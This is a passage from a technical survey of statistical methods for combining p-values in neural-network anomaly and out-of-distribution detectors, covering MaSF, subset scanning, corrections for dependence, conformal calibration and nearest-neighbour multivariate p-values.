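| Stouffer | 89.6% | 84.6% | 95.5% |
| Simes | 89.2% | 83.0% | 97.0% |
| Smallest p-value | 88.5% | 80.9% | 97.2% |
| Largest p-value | 86.5% | 83.3% | 93.1% |

The rules for sparse evidence did best on Textures, where a few scores were excellent on their own and others mediocre, with AUROCs from 83% to 98%. On NINCO no single score stood out, with twelve of the fourteen AUROCs between 77% and 83%, and Stouffer's rule beat taking the smallest p-value by almost four points. This fits the theory, although an AUROC is calculated over a whole collection and doesn't show how the evidence is spread within any one image. On average, Fisher's and Simes's rules differed by only 0.6 points, so the choice between them mattered little for a mixture of anomalies.

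### MaSF: Simes within a layer, Fisher across layers

A detector can also use different rules at different levels. MaSF, the detector of Haroush and colleagues, does so in four steps. For an image that the network classifies as a dog, they are:

1. In each channel, find the largest response and rank it among the largest responses for the training images of dogs. This gives a two-sided p-value for the channel.
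2. In each layer, combine the channel p-values with Simes's rule. The result serves as the layer's p-value.
3. Compute Fisher's statistic F from the layer p-values.
4. Rank F among its values for held-out images of dogs. This gives the final p-value.

Suppose the two smallest p-values in a layer with 64 channels are 0.0004 and 0.001. Simes's candidates are 64 × 0.0004 = 0.026 and 32 × 0.001 = 0.032, so if the other channels are unremarkable, the layer's p-value is 0.026. If two further layers have p-values of 0.058 and 0.40, then F = 14.8. The chi-squared formula gives a p-value of 0.022 for this F, but that would be correct only if the three layers were independent. MaSF instead counts how many held-out dogs have an F of 14.8 or more. If 45 out of 800 do, the final p-value is 46/801, or 0.057.

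The fresh ranking also corrects a bias from the first step. The network learned from the training images, so its responses to normal new images can look slightly unusual next to its responses to the training images. This bias affects the held-out dogs and a new dog alike, so it cancels out in the final comparison.

Simes's rule adjusts for the number of channels in a layer, which puts narrow and wide layers on the same scale. Taking the smallest channel p-value in each layer without this adjustment would not work well, because wide layers almost always contain some extreme channel. If a channel's smallest possible p-value is 1/1,000 and a layer has 512 independent channels, 40% of normal images will reach this minimum somewhere in the layer.

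Haroush and colleagues chose by experiment to use Simes over channels and Fisher over layers. This arrangement detected 96.4% of OOD images at 5% false positives, against 90.1% for the reverse and 95.3% for either rule at both levels. They infer that abnormality tends to spread through the layers, so many layers carry evidence of it. They suggest that Simes suits channels either because only a few channels respond or because the channels are so strongly correlated that adding up their evidence provides little extra information. Another of their experiments favours the second explanation, because detection fell by only about one percentage point when they kept a random 10% of the channels. If only a few channels had carried the evidence, discarding 90% of them should have reduced detection much more.

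The Simes step needs many images per class. With 500 training images of a class, as in CIFAR-100, a two-sided p-value cannot be below 2/501, or about 0.004. If only one channel in a 512-channel layer reaches this minimum, the Simes formula multiplies its p-value by 512, which gives a value above 1 and so provides no evidence. At least 41 channels must reach the minimum to bring the layer's p-value down to 0.05. With 5,000 images per class, the minimum is lower and five channels are enough. Haroush and colleagues attribute MaSF's weaker results on CIFAR-100 to this imbalance between channels and images.

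### Searching for the most surprising group

MaSF groups the p-values by layer in advance, whereas subset scanning searches for the best group for each input. Speakman and colleagues applied subset scanning to neural networks in *Subset Scanning Over Neural Network Activations* (2018). Cintas, Speakman and colleagues used it on autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks via Subset Scanning of Autoencoder Activations and Reconstruction Error* (2020).

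The method computes a p-value for every node, meaning every single number in a layer's output. For a group of N nodes and a threshold α, let N_α be the number of nodes in the group with p-values of at most α. On a normal input, the expected share of such nodes is α. The score measures how far the observed share x = N_α/N exceeds it:

score = N · [x ln(x/α) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − α))].

This is the Berk–Jones statistic, a non-parametric scan statistic, meaning that it assumes no particular distribution for the activations. The method maximises the score over all groups and thresholds.

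A layer with J nodes has 2^J possible groups, and J is 16,384 for a layer with 16 channels of 32 by 32. Trying them all is impossible, but there is no need to. For a fixed α, adding a node with a p-value of at most α always raises the score, and adding any other node lowers it. The best group therefore consists of exactly the nodes at or below α. For such a group x = 1, and the score reduces to k · ln(1/α), where k is the number of nodes. It is highest when α is no larger than necessary, so α should equal the largest p-value in the group. The detector only has to sort the p-values and find the maximum of

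k · ln(1/p_(k)), for k = 1, …, J.

This takes J evaluations instead of 2^J and still finds the exact maximum.

With p-values of 0.001, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the highest score is 6.9, from the first node alone. With 0.05, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, the score rises from 3.0 to 5.6, 7.6 and 9.2 as the group grows, so the method selects all four nodes. It can therefore respond to evidence concentrated in a few nodes or spread across many, and it shows which nodes were unusual. The maximum over so many groups is large even for normal inputs, so the score can't be read as a p-value, and the detector has to compare it with the scores of normal images.

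The search is biased towards large groups. If 1,000 p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they are for a normal input, the score peaks at 368 for a group of 368 nodes. Ten nodes with p-values of 0.001 would score only 69 on their own, so they could hardly affect the maximum. Cintas and colleagues limit the problem by considering only p-values below a set ceiling. *Calibrated Nonparametric Scan Statistics for Anomalous Pattern Detection in Graphs* (2022) reports the same problem in large networks of data points, where uncalibrated scans select an α that is too large and fail to identify the affected group.

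Scanning also requires choosing a layer. Cintas and colleagues altered small pictures of clothing with the basic iterative method, which repeats the FGSM attack in small steps. The AUROC was 0.96 at the autoencoder's first convolutional layer, 0.52 at the second and 0.34 at the sixth. An AUROC below 0.5 means the altered pictures tended to look less anomalous than the clean ones.

*Deep Mining* (Speakman et al., 2020) searches for a group of inputs and a group of nodes at the same time. Detection improves as the share of altered images in the batch grows, because those images disturb the same nodes. *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (Rateike, Cintas et al., 2023) scans language model activations for patterns linked to false statements.

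### How uninformative statistics dilute the evidence

Statistics that do not respond to an anomaly weaken the evidence under all of these rules, though in different ways. Simes's rule multiplies the smallest p-value by m, the number of statistics, so a single small p-value must be at most 0.05/m to raise an alarm at the 5% level on its own. This threshold is about 0.006 with eight statistics and 0.0025 with twenty.

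Under Fisher's rule, each uninformative statistic adds a random amount to F, with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The detector can correct for the mean but not for the variation. A p-value of 0.001 contributes 13.8, which is 11.8 more than the mean. This excess stands out less as more statistics are combined, because the standard deviation of F on normal inputs grows from 2.8 with two independent statistics to 5.7 with eight and 8.9 with twenty.

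The table gives each rule's detection rate at a 5% false positive rate. It uses the earlier example of an anomaly that shifts only one of several independent Gaussian statistics, by 2 standard deviations.

| Number of statistics | Simes | Fisher | Stouffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| 2 | 53% | 51% | 41% |
| 8 | 34% | 27% | 17% |
| 20 | 25% | 17% | 12% |

Simes's rule loses the least because only one statistic carries evidence of the anomaly. If the anomaly instead shifts every statistic by 1 standard deviation, adding statistics improves detection. Stouffer's rule detects 26% of these anomalies with one statistic and 88% with eight. A Bonferroni test on the smallest of the eight p-values detects only 43%.

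Dadalto and colleagues tested every subset of their fourteen scores to measure how much including too many worsens detection. The best four had an average AUROC of 91.4%, compared with 89.8% for all fourteen under Fisher's rule. However, they could identify these four only because they had the OOD images, and the best four for a hard collection had no score in common with the best four for an easy one. Dropping the worst single score did not always help, because a weak score can still detect anomalies that the others miss.

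Dilution may also explain why MaSF does poorly on anomalies that resemble the training data. Haroush and colleagues found that when a network trained on CIFAR-10 is given CIFAR-100 photographs, its highest class probability is a better OOD score than MaSF. They suggest that early layers respond to basic features, which the two collections share, so only the last layers can separate them. Giving the final layer more weight in Fisher's sum improved detection in these cases. But choosing the weight requires guessing what the anomalies will be like, and the extra weight would reduce power against any that mainly disturb the early layers.

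## Keeping the false alarm rate correct when statistics are dependent

Fisher's and Stouffer's formulas assume that the p-values are independent. But the layers of a network all process the same image, and each uses the output of earlier layers, so a normal image that looks slightly odd at one layer tends to look odd at the next.

The extreme case is a detector with 11 statistics that are copies of one another. All 11 then give a normal input the same p-value p, and Fisher's statistic is F = −22 ln p. A chi-squared variable with 22 degrees of freedom exceeds 33.9 with probability 5%, so the detector raises an alarm when F ≥ 33.9, which means p ≤ 0.214. It therefore flags 21% of normal inputs instead of 5%. The mean of F is 22 whether the statistics are copies or independent, but its standard deviation is 22 for copies and 6.6 for independent statistics, whose high and low values partly cancel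 out.

The table gives the actual false alarm rates of five rules for 11 copies.

| Rule | Nominal rate 5% | Nominal rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Stouffer | 31% | 24% |
| Fisher | 21% | 16% |
| Simes | 5% | 1% |
| Cauchy | 5% | 1% |
| Bonferroni | 0.45% | 0.09% |

The relative error is larger at stricter levels. The false alarm rate of Fisher's rule is about four times the nominal rate at 5% and sixteen times at 1%. Even weak dependence can raise the false alarm rate substantially when there are many statistics. If every pair of m Gaussian statistics has correlation ρ, the variance of Stouffer's Z is 1 + (m − 1)ρ instead of 1. With 11 statistics, a correlation of 0.1 doubles the variance and raises the false alarm rate from 5% to 12%.

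### Ranking the combined score

Haroush and colleagues object that JTLA's final output is not a valid p-value, because JTLA combines p-values without accounting for the dependence between them. They are right, and this matters to anyone who wants to read the output as a probability or combine it with another detector's p-value. But the objection doesn't show that JTLA raises too many false alarms. JTLA sets its threshold from the scores of normal images, which already reflect any dependence between the layers, and not from the chi-squared formula. Haroush and colleagues also set thresholds from normal data when they compare detectors, and they call adjusting the threshold equivalent to adjusting the p-value.

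MaSF's last step solves both problems by ranking the combined score among the scores of held-out normal inputs. The result is a conformal p-value, which is valid however strongly the statistics depend on one another. In the example with 11 copies, 5% of normal inputs have an F of 65.9 or more, so the ranking effectively raises the threshold from 33.9 to about 66.

This remedy corrects the false alarm rate, but the higher threshold makes anomalies harder to detect. Haroush and colleagues suspect that this is why MaSF performs less well on DenseNet, a network that passes each layer's output to many later layers, which makes the layers' statistics more alike.

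The held-out inputs must be new to the network. In their main benchmark, Haroush and colleagues used only training images, and they acknowledge that this broke their guarantee. When they repeated the experiment with held-out images, the detection rates hardly changed.

The false alarm rate can also exceed its target when the detector tests an image against its predicted class. If the detector ranks a predicted dog among images of true dogs, a normal cat that the network mistakes for a dog may look unusual. Haroush and colleagues bound the false alarm rate by a · P(correct prediction) + P(wrong prediction). For a network with 95% accuracy and a = 0.05, the bound is 9.75%. Ranking the image among held-out images that the network also classified as dogs removes the problem, because these include the same kinds of mistake.

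### Correcting the formulas for correlation

If the detector's designer wants to keep a formula, the usual correction to Fisher's rule is Brown's, from 1975. It assumes that F behaves like a chi-squared variable multiplied by a constant c, and chooses c and the degrees of freedom f to match the mean and variance of F on normal data. The mean is always 2m. If the variance is V, then

c = V/(4m) and f = 8m²/V.

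For independent p-values, V is 4m, so c = 1 and f = 2m, which gives the ordinary formula. For m copies of the same p-value p, V is 4m², so c = m and f = 2. The corrected test then compares −2 ln p with a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, which gives exactly p.

Hartung's 1999 correction to Stouffer's rule divides Z by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ) and estimates ρ from the p-values of the one input under test. The basic estimate is 1 minus the sample variance of the Gaussian scores, because the scores of strongly correlated statistics lie close together. This estimate is rough when there are few statistics, and an anomaly that disturbs only one of them increases the variance and makes the correlation look weaker than it is. A detector with access to normal images can estimate ρ from those instead.

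If V and ρ are known, both corrections are exact for independent statistics and for identical copies of one statistic, but approximate for most cases in between. Brown's correction matches the mean and variance of F, but false alarms depend on its upper tail. A designer with enough normal data to check the tail could rank the combined score against the same data instead.

### Rules that hold under any dependence

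Some rules for combining p-values need no information about their dependence. The Bonferroni correction is one, because the probability that at least one of m p-values is a/m or less cannot exceed m · a/m = a. Vovk and Wang (2020) proved that twice the arithmetic mean of any p-values is a valid p-value, and so is the geometric mean multiplied by e (about 2.72). Haroush and colleagues suggest these rules as a possible improvement to their own detector.

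The result for the arithmetic mean has a short proof. For a fixed level a, each p-value p gets the weight (2/a)(1 − p/a) if it is below a, and 0 otherwise. A uniform p-value has an average weight of 1, so the mean weight of m uniform p-values also averages 1, however they depend on one another. The weight is a convex function of p, so the mean weight is at least the weight of the mean p-value, which is at least 1/a when the mean p-value is a/2 or less. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with an average of 1 is 1/a or more with probability at most a, so the mean p-value is a/2 or less with probability at most a.

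Simes's rule is valid for independent p-values and for some kinds of positive dependence. With m statistics, the worst possible dependence can raise its false alarm rate to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m times the nominal level, which is about three times for 11 statistics. Multiplying the combined p-value by this sum makes the rule valid under any dependence. The table applies these rules to the two sets of p-values used earlier to compare sparse and dense evidence.

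| Rule | 0.001, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher, assuming independence | 0.031 | 0.006 |
| Bonferroni | 0.004 | 0.20 |
| Simes, times 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 | 0.008 | 0.21 |
| Geometric mean, times e | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Arithmetic mean, times 2 | 0.90 | 0.145 |

None of the four rules that are valid under any dependence flags the second input at the 5% level, although Fisher's rule gives it a p-value of 0.006. Being this conservative is justified if nothing is known about the dependence, because four nearly identical statistics with p-values between 0.05 and 0.10 provide little more evidence than one of them.

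Later work by Gasparin, Wang and Ramdas shows that the rules can be less conservative if the p-values are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. The detector can then compute the average of the first p-value, of the first two, and so on, and double the smallest of these averages. The p-values from a network's layers aren't exchangeable, because neighbouring layers are more alike than distant ones, but shuffling them at random makes them exchangeable. The result then depends on the shuffled order. For the first input in the table, it is 0.002 if the shuffle puts 0.001 first and at least 0.50 otherwise.

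### The test of Magesh and colleagues

Magesh and colleagues use the corrected form of Simes's rule with conformal p-values. Their test has four steps:

1. Rank each of the K statistics among its values on the calibration set, which gives K conformal p-values.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Compare the i-th smallest with the threshold a · i / (C(K) · K), where C(K) = (1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K).
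4. Raise an alarm if any p-value is at or below its threshold.

The sum in C(K) protects against dependence. To see why, suppose for now that the p-values are exact and that ε is 0. If the i-th threshold is the highest one that the sorted p-values meet, then exactly i of them lie at or below it. We give each of these i p-values a 1/i share of the alarm, so the false alarm rate is the sum of the average shares of the K statistics.

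A p-value between threshold j − 1 and threshold j can take part only in alarms with i ≥ j, so its share is at most 1/j. It falls in this band with probability a/(C(K) · K). Summed over the bands, each statistic's contribution to the false alarm probability is at most a/(C(K) · K) times 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. The K statistics together therefore contribute at most a, whether or not they are independent.

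The factor 1 + ε allows for an unlucky calibration set. With K = 11 and ε = 1, C(K) is 2 × 3.02 = 6.04. For a = 0.05, the lowest threshold is 0.05/(6.04 × 11) = 0.000753. The smallest possible conformal p-value with n calibration inputs is 1/(n + 1), so a p-value can reach this threshold only if n is at least 1,328. With 1,000 calibration inputs, an alarm requires very small p-values from at least two statistics, so one extreme statistic can't trigger it alone. With fewer than 120, the test can never raise an alarm.

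The protection makes the test strict. If the 11 statistics were independent, or exact copies of one another, the test's false alarm rate would be about 0.05/6.04, or 0.8%, instead of the permitted 5%.

### A guarantee for the calibration set in hand

Conformal p-values keep the false alarm rate at or below a only on average over possible calibration sets. The rate for a single set can be higher, and Bates and colleagues describe how it varies. If the score is continuous and l is (n + 1)a rounded down, the false alarm rate for a random calibration set follows a Beta distribution with parameters l and n + 1 − l.

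With 99 calibration inputs and a = 0.05, the false alarm rate follows a beta distribution with parameters 5 and 95. Its mean is 5%, but about one calibration set in eleven gives a rate above 8%. With 999 inputs the standard deviation is 0.7 percentage points, so a rate above 8% is very unlikely. Lower nominal rates need more calibration data, because the relative spread is roughly 1/√(na). At a nominal 1%, about 3% of calibration sets with 1,600 inputs still give a rate above 1.5%.

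Bates and colleagues enlarge the p-values to control the false alarm rate for the particular calibration set in use. With 1,000 calibration inputs, their adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. With probability 90% over the choice of calibration set, the adjusted p-values are valid at every significance level simultaneously.

Magesh and colleagues lower the thresholds instead. They prove that a large enough calibration set gives a false alarm rate of at most a, with probability 1 − δ over the choice of set. Their proof requires that no statistic fall below any threshold more than 1 + ε times as often as intended. With 11 statistics and 11 thresholds, there are 121 such conditions, and the proof allows each to fail with probability at most δ/121.

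For a = 0.05, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, the guarantee requires about 21,000 calibration inputs. With 1,328 inputs, one extreme statistic can trigger an alarm, but that is far too few for the guarantee. The Bonferroni version of the test, which compares every p-value with a/((1 + ε)K), needs about 4,000 inputs, but Magesh and colleagues found that it detects slightly fewer anomalies.

Ranking one combined score gives the same kind of guarantee with much less data, because there is only one threshold to control. With 999 held-out inputs, an operator who raises an alarm at p-values of 0.041 or less, instead of 0.05, keeps the true false alarm rate at or below 5% with probability above 90%. The combined score must be fixed beforehand, so the separate p-values have to come from other data. MaSF uses the training images for this.

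Magesh and colleagues used 5,000 calibration images in their experiments, but their condition requires about 10,600 at a = 0.1 with the same ε and δ. The false alarm rates they measured still stayed within the bound for two networks and two collections of images. For ResNet on house numbers, the measured rate was close to the bound, which is surprising for such a strict test. One possible reason is that the calibration images came from the training data, which could make the p-values of new normal images too small.

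### Choosing statistics that look independent

A designer can also try to remove the dependence itself. *RealStats* (Zisman and Shaham, 2026) takes this approach in a detector of AI-generated images, with real photographs as the normal inputs. It adds a little noise to an image and measures how much the features extracted by a pretrained network change. It uses six networks and two noise strengths, which gives 12 statistics, and converts each one to a two-sided p-value.

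For every pair of statistics, the method sorts the p-values of real images into 15 bins per statistic and computes the chi-squared measure of dependence from the resulting table. In a large sample, a chi-squared test rejects independence even when the dependence is trivial, so the method uses Cramér's V, which rescales the measure to run from 0 for independence to 1 for complete dependence. It accepts a pair if V is at most 0.07. It then links every accepted pair in a graph and searches for groups in which all the statistics are linked to one another.

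Pairwise independence doesn't guarantee joint independence, so Zisman and Shaham also check whether the combined p-values of real images are uniform. They keep the groups that pass a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the observed distribution with the uniform one. Among these, they prefer groups that include two networks known to produce informative features.

The limit of 0.07 still allows enough dependence to distort the false alarm rate. The one-sided p-values of two Gaussian statistics with a correlation of 0.25 have a V of about 0.07 when sorted into 15 bins. Combining four statistics with this correlation by Stouffer's rule would give a false alarm rate of about 11% instead of the nominal 5%. Zisman and Shaham's default rule, which takes the smallest p-value, is safer because positive dependence usually makes it raise fewer false alarms than its formula predicts. The method still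 depends heavily on the uniformity check, which may miss moderate errors if the sample is small. As Zisman and Shaham acknowledge, the selection can also discard a useful statistic because it resembles another. Ranking the combined score would let them keep it.

### Test inputs that share a calibration set

Dependence can arise between inputs as well as between the statistics of one input. This happens even if the detector computes only one statistic per input, because it compares them all with the same calibration set. If that set happens to contain unusually low scores, every later input looks more unusual than it should.

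This matters when an operator combines p-values across a batch to test whether it contains any anomalies. Bates and colleagues show that with n calibration inputs, the p-values of two normal inputs have a correlation of 1/(n + 2). This correlation is small, but its effect adds up over the many pairs in a large batch. With γ test inputs per calibration input, it multiplies the variance of Fisher's statistic by about 1 + γ. When γ is three, Fisher's rule set to a 5% false alarm rate wrongly flags 20.5% of large normal batches. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is at least about 72%.

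Bates and colleagues correct Fisher's rule by dividing the difference between F and its mean by √(1 + γ). Dividing F itself would also shrink the mean and make the test too cautious. Bates and colleagues also prove that the p-values of different normal inputs have a form of positive dependence under which some procedures for testing many inputs remain valid. Magesh and colleagues note that they cannot rely on this result for several statistics of the same input, so their thresholds include the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K.

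### When normal data change

All these guarantees assume that new normal inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration set. In *How Many Categories Are Enough?*, Thai and Nguyen (2026) measured what happens when this assumption fails, using a detector of manufacturing defects that has only a few normal images of each product. The detector uses a single score, but ranks it as the final step of a combined test does.

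With four calibration images and a nominal rate of 20%, the detector flagged 21.2% of normal images in MVTec, a collection with 15 categories of objects and textures. The rate rose to 34.1% when Thai and Nguyen added noise to the test images but not to the calibration images, and to 33.6% with JPEG compression. On VisA, another collection, the rate stayed below 15% under every change they tried. The difference arose because noise and compression increased the scores of normal images in MVTec but hardly affected them in VisA.

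More calibration images did not solve the problem. With eight, the possible p-values are multiples of 1/9, so a nominal false alarm rate of 20% is effectively 11.1%. The detector still flagged 28.1% of the noisy normal images.

Thai and Nguyen also asked how much data from other products an operator would need to guarantee a threshold for a new one. In the worst case, a threshold raises a false alarm on every image of some products and on no image of the others. If 20% of products had these false alarms, 13 random products would all be free of them with probability 5.5%, and 14 with probability 4.4%. Guaranteeing a 20% false alarm rate with 95% confidence therefore takes at least 14 products with no false alarms, and a 5% rate takes at least 59. More images of the same products don't count towards these numbers.

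A change in the normal data can invalidate the p-values even when the detector still works. Zisman and Shaham calibrated their detector on 1,000 faces from one collection and tested it on 30,000 from another. The p-values of the real faces were no longer uniform, but the AUROC was still 0.79. They recommend detecting such shifts by checking whether the p-values of new normal images are uniform.

Detection can also collapse, as Kim, Kim and Woo (2026) found in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*. They tried to recognise fake faces that they had altered to fool deepfake detectors, by measuring Mahalanobis distances at five layers of an image network and combining them with logistic regression. In a pilot with 100 images of each kind, the AUROC was 1.000. They then refitted the Gaussian distributions behind the distances to the pilot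 images and 24,404 test images together, but kept the decision boundary from the pilot. The average distance rose from 224 to 1,514, and the detector caught none of the 1,002 altered faces.

Kim and colleagues blame the broader covariance of the refitted Gaussians, although that alone would shorten the distances. Ranking against recomputed normal distances would have cancelled a simple change of scale. None of their five attempted fixes, which included standardising the features, raised detection above 4.4%, so the scale was probably not the only problem. Recalibration can restore the false alarm rate, but it does not help detection if the statistics no longer differ between normal and altered images.

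Another detector in the same study had the opposite fault. It measured how the outputs of eight deepfake detectors changed when Kim and colleagues cropped the image. It wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of unaltered fakes in the pilot, but on the test set its false alarm rate was 6.7% for images with an estimated JPEG quality of 90 or more and 87.2% for those below 50, because compression changed the outputs in much the same way as an attack. A new threshold could bring the average rate down to 5%, but heavily compressed images would still cause a disproportionate share of the false alarms. Making the rate equal across quality bands would require a separate calibration set for each band, large enough for the chosen false alarm rate.

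## One p-value from the joint distribution

A combination rule works from separate p-values, each of which compares one statistic with its own null distribution. None of them records how the statistics normally vary together. The joint method compares the whole statistic vector with the vectors of normal inputs. These have a density f₀, which is high where normal vectors crowd together and low where they are rare. The multivariate p-value of an observed vector t is the probability that a normal input gives a vector T in a place at least as sparse:

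p(t) = P(f₀(T) ≤ f₀(t)), for normal inputs.

This is an ordinary p-value whose test statistic is −f₀(T), so the argument for a single score still applies. The p-values of normal inputs are uniform if the density has no flat regions, where many vectors would tie.

In the earlier example of two Gaussian statistics with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9, the squared Mahalanobis distance d² from the mean is 4.2 at (2, 2) and 80 at (2, −2). The density falls as d² rises, so the p-value is the probability that a vector drawn from this distribution has a squared distance of d² or more, which is e^(−d²/2). This gives 0.12 for (2, 2) and e^(−40), or about 4 in 10^18, for (2, −2). Every coordinate in both vectors is 2 standard deviations from its mean, but the two statistics normally rise and fall together. Their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.45, so the difference of 4 at (2, −2)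 is almost nine standard deviations from its mean.

Fisher's formula puts these vectors in the opposite order. With one-sided p-values, it gives 0.004 for (2, 2) and 0.11 for (2, −2), because it treats the −2 as evidence that the input is normal. Ranking Fisher's statistic among its values for normal inputs would correct the false alarm rate without changing the order.

The joint p-value therefore helps most against anomalies that break the usual relation between statistics. At a 5% false-positive rate, a test on the joint p-value detects 98.5% of anomalies that shift the means to (1, −1), while a test on the sum of the statistics detects 5%. If the shift is (1, 1), which follows the correlation, the joint test detects 14% and the sum test detects 27%.

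### Why low density counts as extreme

Single scores have a natural order, from ordinary to unusual, but vectors do not. A detector with a 5% false positive rate must flag everything outside a region that contains 95% of normal vectors, and many regions qualify. The region where the density of normal vectors exceeds a threshold has the smallest volume. If another region left out a dense patch but included a sparse patch with the same share of normal vectors, swapping them would keep the total at 95% and shrink the region, because the dense patch takes up less room.

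A small acceptance region is desirable if anomalies could be anywhere. If their vectors are spread evenly over the space, the share that the detector misses is proportional to the region's volume.

Zhao and Saligrama (2009), in *Anomaly Detection with Score functions based on Nearest Neighbor Graphs*, give a more general definition. If anomalies have the density f₁, the p-value is

p(t) = P(f₁(T)/f₀(T) ≥ f₁(t)/f₀(t)), for normal inputs.

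They prove that a test on this p-value is the most powerful at any false positive rate. When f₁ is constant, the definition reduces to the one based on f₀ alone. For two independent Gaussian statistics and a known shift of (1, 1), it gives the sum test again.

Using f₀ alone therefore amounts to assuming that anomalies are uniformly distributed. Qian, Root and colleagues (2014) acknowledge this assumption in *A Rank-SVM Approach to Anomaly Detection* and note that training data usually contain no anomalies that could support a better one.

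### From K-LPE to aK-LPE

Nobody knows f₀ for a real network, and estimating a density in many dimensions is hard. But the p-value depends only on which vectors have a lower density than t, so the detector needs the order of the densities and not their values. Distances to neighbours provide this order. A small ball of radius r around t has volume c·r^d, where d is the number of statistics and c is a constant. Of n normal vectors, about n · f₀(t) · c · r^d fall inside it. If r is the distance to the K-th nearest neighbour, this number is K, which gives

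r ≈ (K / (n · c · f₀(t)))^(1/d).

The distance grows as the surroundings become sparser. K, n and c are the same for every vector, so they do not affect the order.

Zhao and Saligrama's estimator, K-LPE (localized p-value estimation), is the share of normal vectors that are at least as far from their own K-th neighbour as the new vector is from its K-th neighbour. They found that setting K to about n^0.4 generally worked well, and JTLA uses the same formula for its number of neighbours.

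Qian and Saligrama (2012), in *New statistic in P-value estimation for anomaly detection*, replaced the single distance with an average, which gives aK-LPE. JTLA applies it in four steps:

1. Compute the statistic vectors of the stored normal images, for example 800 vectors of eight numbers for the images that the network classifies as dogs.
2. For each of these vectors, average the distances to its k/2-th through 3k/2-th nearest neighbours among the others. With k = 15, these are the 8th to the 22nd.
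3. Compute the same average for the new image's vector.
4. Take the share of normal vectors whose average is at least as large.

If the new vector's average distance is 2.1 and 24 of the 800 normal vectors have an average of 2.1 or more, the p-value is 24/800 = 0.03. JTLA repeats this for each candidate true class. To make each estimate less variable, Raghuram and colleagues also average it over a hundred bootstrap samples, which are random redraws of the normal vectors.

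The formula omits the 1 that the conformal p-value adds to its count, so a vector more isolated than all 800 normal ones gets a p-value of zero. JTLA's logarithmic score is then infinite unless the software sets a minimum p-value.

Qian, Root and Saligrama (2015) analyse a weighted version of the average in *Learning Efficient Anomaly Detectors from K-NN Graphs*. The distance to the i-th neighbour grows roughly as i^(1/d), so they multiply it by (k/i)^(1/d) to put the distances on the scale of the k-th. With eight statistics, the weights run only from about 1.09 for the nearest neighbour in the average to 0.95 for the farthest, and Qian and Saligrama's successors omit them in practice.

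The choice of k seems to matter little, at least in two dimensions. Qian and colleagues (2015) drew 600 normal vectors from a mixture of two Gaussians and spread the anomalies evenly over a square. The AUROC of aK-LPE stayed between 91.9% and 92.5% as k rose from 5 to 40, while an ideal detector that knew both densities reached 92.9%. This test favoured the method, which assumes uniform anomalies.

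Raghuram and colleagues take their definition of the multivariate p-value from *Learning Minimum Volume Sets and Anomaly Detectors from KNN Graphs* (Root, Saligrama and Qian, 2016). The paper also describes a way to avoid searching for neighbours when a new input arrives. The detector computes the neighbour distances of the training vectors once, then trains a function to put pairs of these vectors in the same order as their distances do. For a new input, it evaluates the function and ranks the result among the values for the training vectors. This saves time and can smooth out some of the noise in the distances.

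### What the consistency theorem guarantees

Zhao and Saligrama prove that K-LPE is consistent, meaning that its estimate for any fixed vector converges to the true p-value as the number of normal vectors grows. Qian and colleagues (2015) prove the same for the averaged distance. Between them, the proofs assume that

- the normal vectors are independent draws from a smooth density on a bounded region,
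- the density stays above some positive constant throughout that region,
- the density has no flat regions, and
- k grows with the number of vectors, but more slowly.

As the data grow, neighbour distances correctly rank any two vectors of different density. The share of normal vectors with larger distances then approaches the corresponding probability, as the law of large numbers would suggest.

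To keep the comparisons independent, Qian and colleagues (2015) give every ranked vector its own block of neighbours. With 10,000 vectors, for example, they could rank the new vector against 100 others, each with a block of 99. That would waste most of the data, so in practice detectors use the same vectors both as neighbours and for ranking, a case the proof does not cover.

JTLA's statistics also fit the conditions poorly. They are based on counts of neighbours, so they take only a limited number of values and have no smooth density. Near the output of a network, the neighbours of many normal images probably all belong to the predicted class, which would give these images the same statistic. The requirement that the density stay above a positive constant also rules out long tails, where the smallest p-values arise.

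Even when its conditions hold, the theorem applies only in the limit of infinite data, so it doesn't give the false alarm rate for 800 vectors. Zhao and Saligrama measured the rate on a two-dimensional benchmark with 109 training points. At nominal rates of 5% and 8%, the detector flagged 6% and 9% of normal points. With only 108 normal test points, chance could explain these differences, so the experiment rules out only a large error in the false alarm rate.

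### The probability that all statistics are at least as large

JTLA's optional terms for pairs of layers use another kind of joint probability, the joint tail:

H(t₁, t₂) = P(T₁ ≥ t₁ and T₂ ≥ t₂), for normal inputs.

JTLA estimates it by counting normal images. The table compares it with the density-based p-value and Fisher's formula for two Gaussian statistics with correlation 0.9.

| Vector | Density-based p-value | Joint tail | Fisher, assuming independence |
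|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 0.12 | 0.013 | 0.004 |
| (2, −2) | 4 × 10^(−18) | 0.023 | 0.11 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| (−2, −2) | 0.12 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The joint tail for (2, −2) is about the same as the p-value of the first statistic alone, because nearly all normal vectors satisfy T₂ ≥ −2, so it doesn't reflect how unusual the combination is. For two high values, the joint tail is smaller if they seldom occur together. At (2, 2), it is 0.0005 for independent layers, compared with 0.013 when the correlation is 0.9.

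The joint tail is too small to be a valid p-value. For two independent statistics, it equals the product of their p-values. By the formula behind Fisher's rule, this product is at most a with probability

a + a · ln(1/a).

For a = 0.05, this is 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20, so 20% of normal inputs have a joint tail of 0.05 or less.

The joint tail of a vector is the probability of the quadrant above and to the right of it. For independent Gaussian statistics, the quadrants that start at (1.65, −3), (0.76, 0.76) and (−3, 1.65) each contain about 5% of normal vectors, but because the quadrants differ, together they contain more than 5%. The density-based p-value avoids this problem because its regions are nested, each stricter one inside the last.

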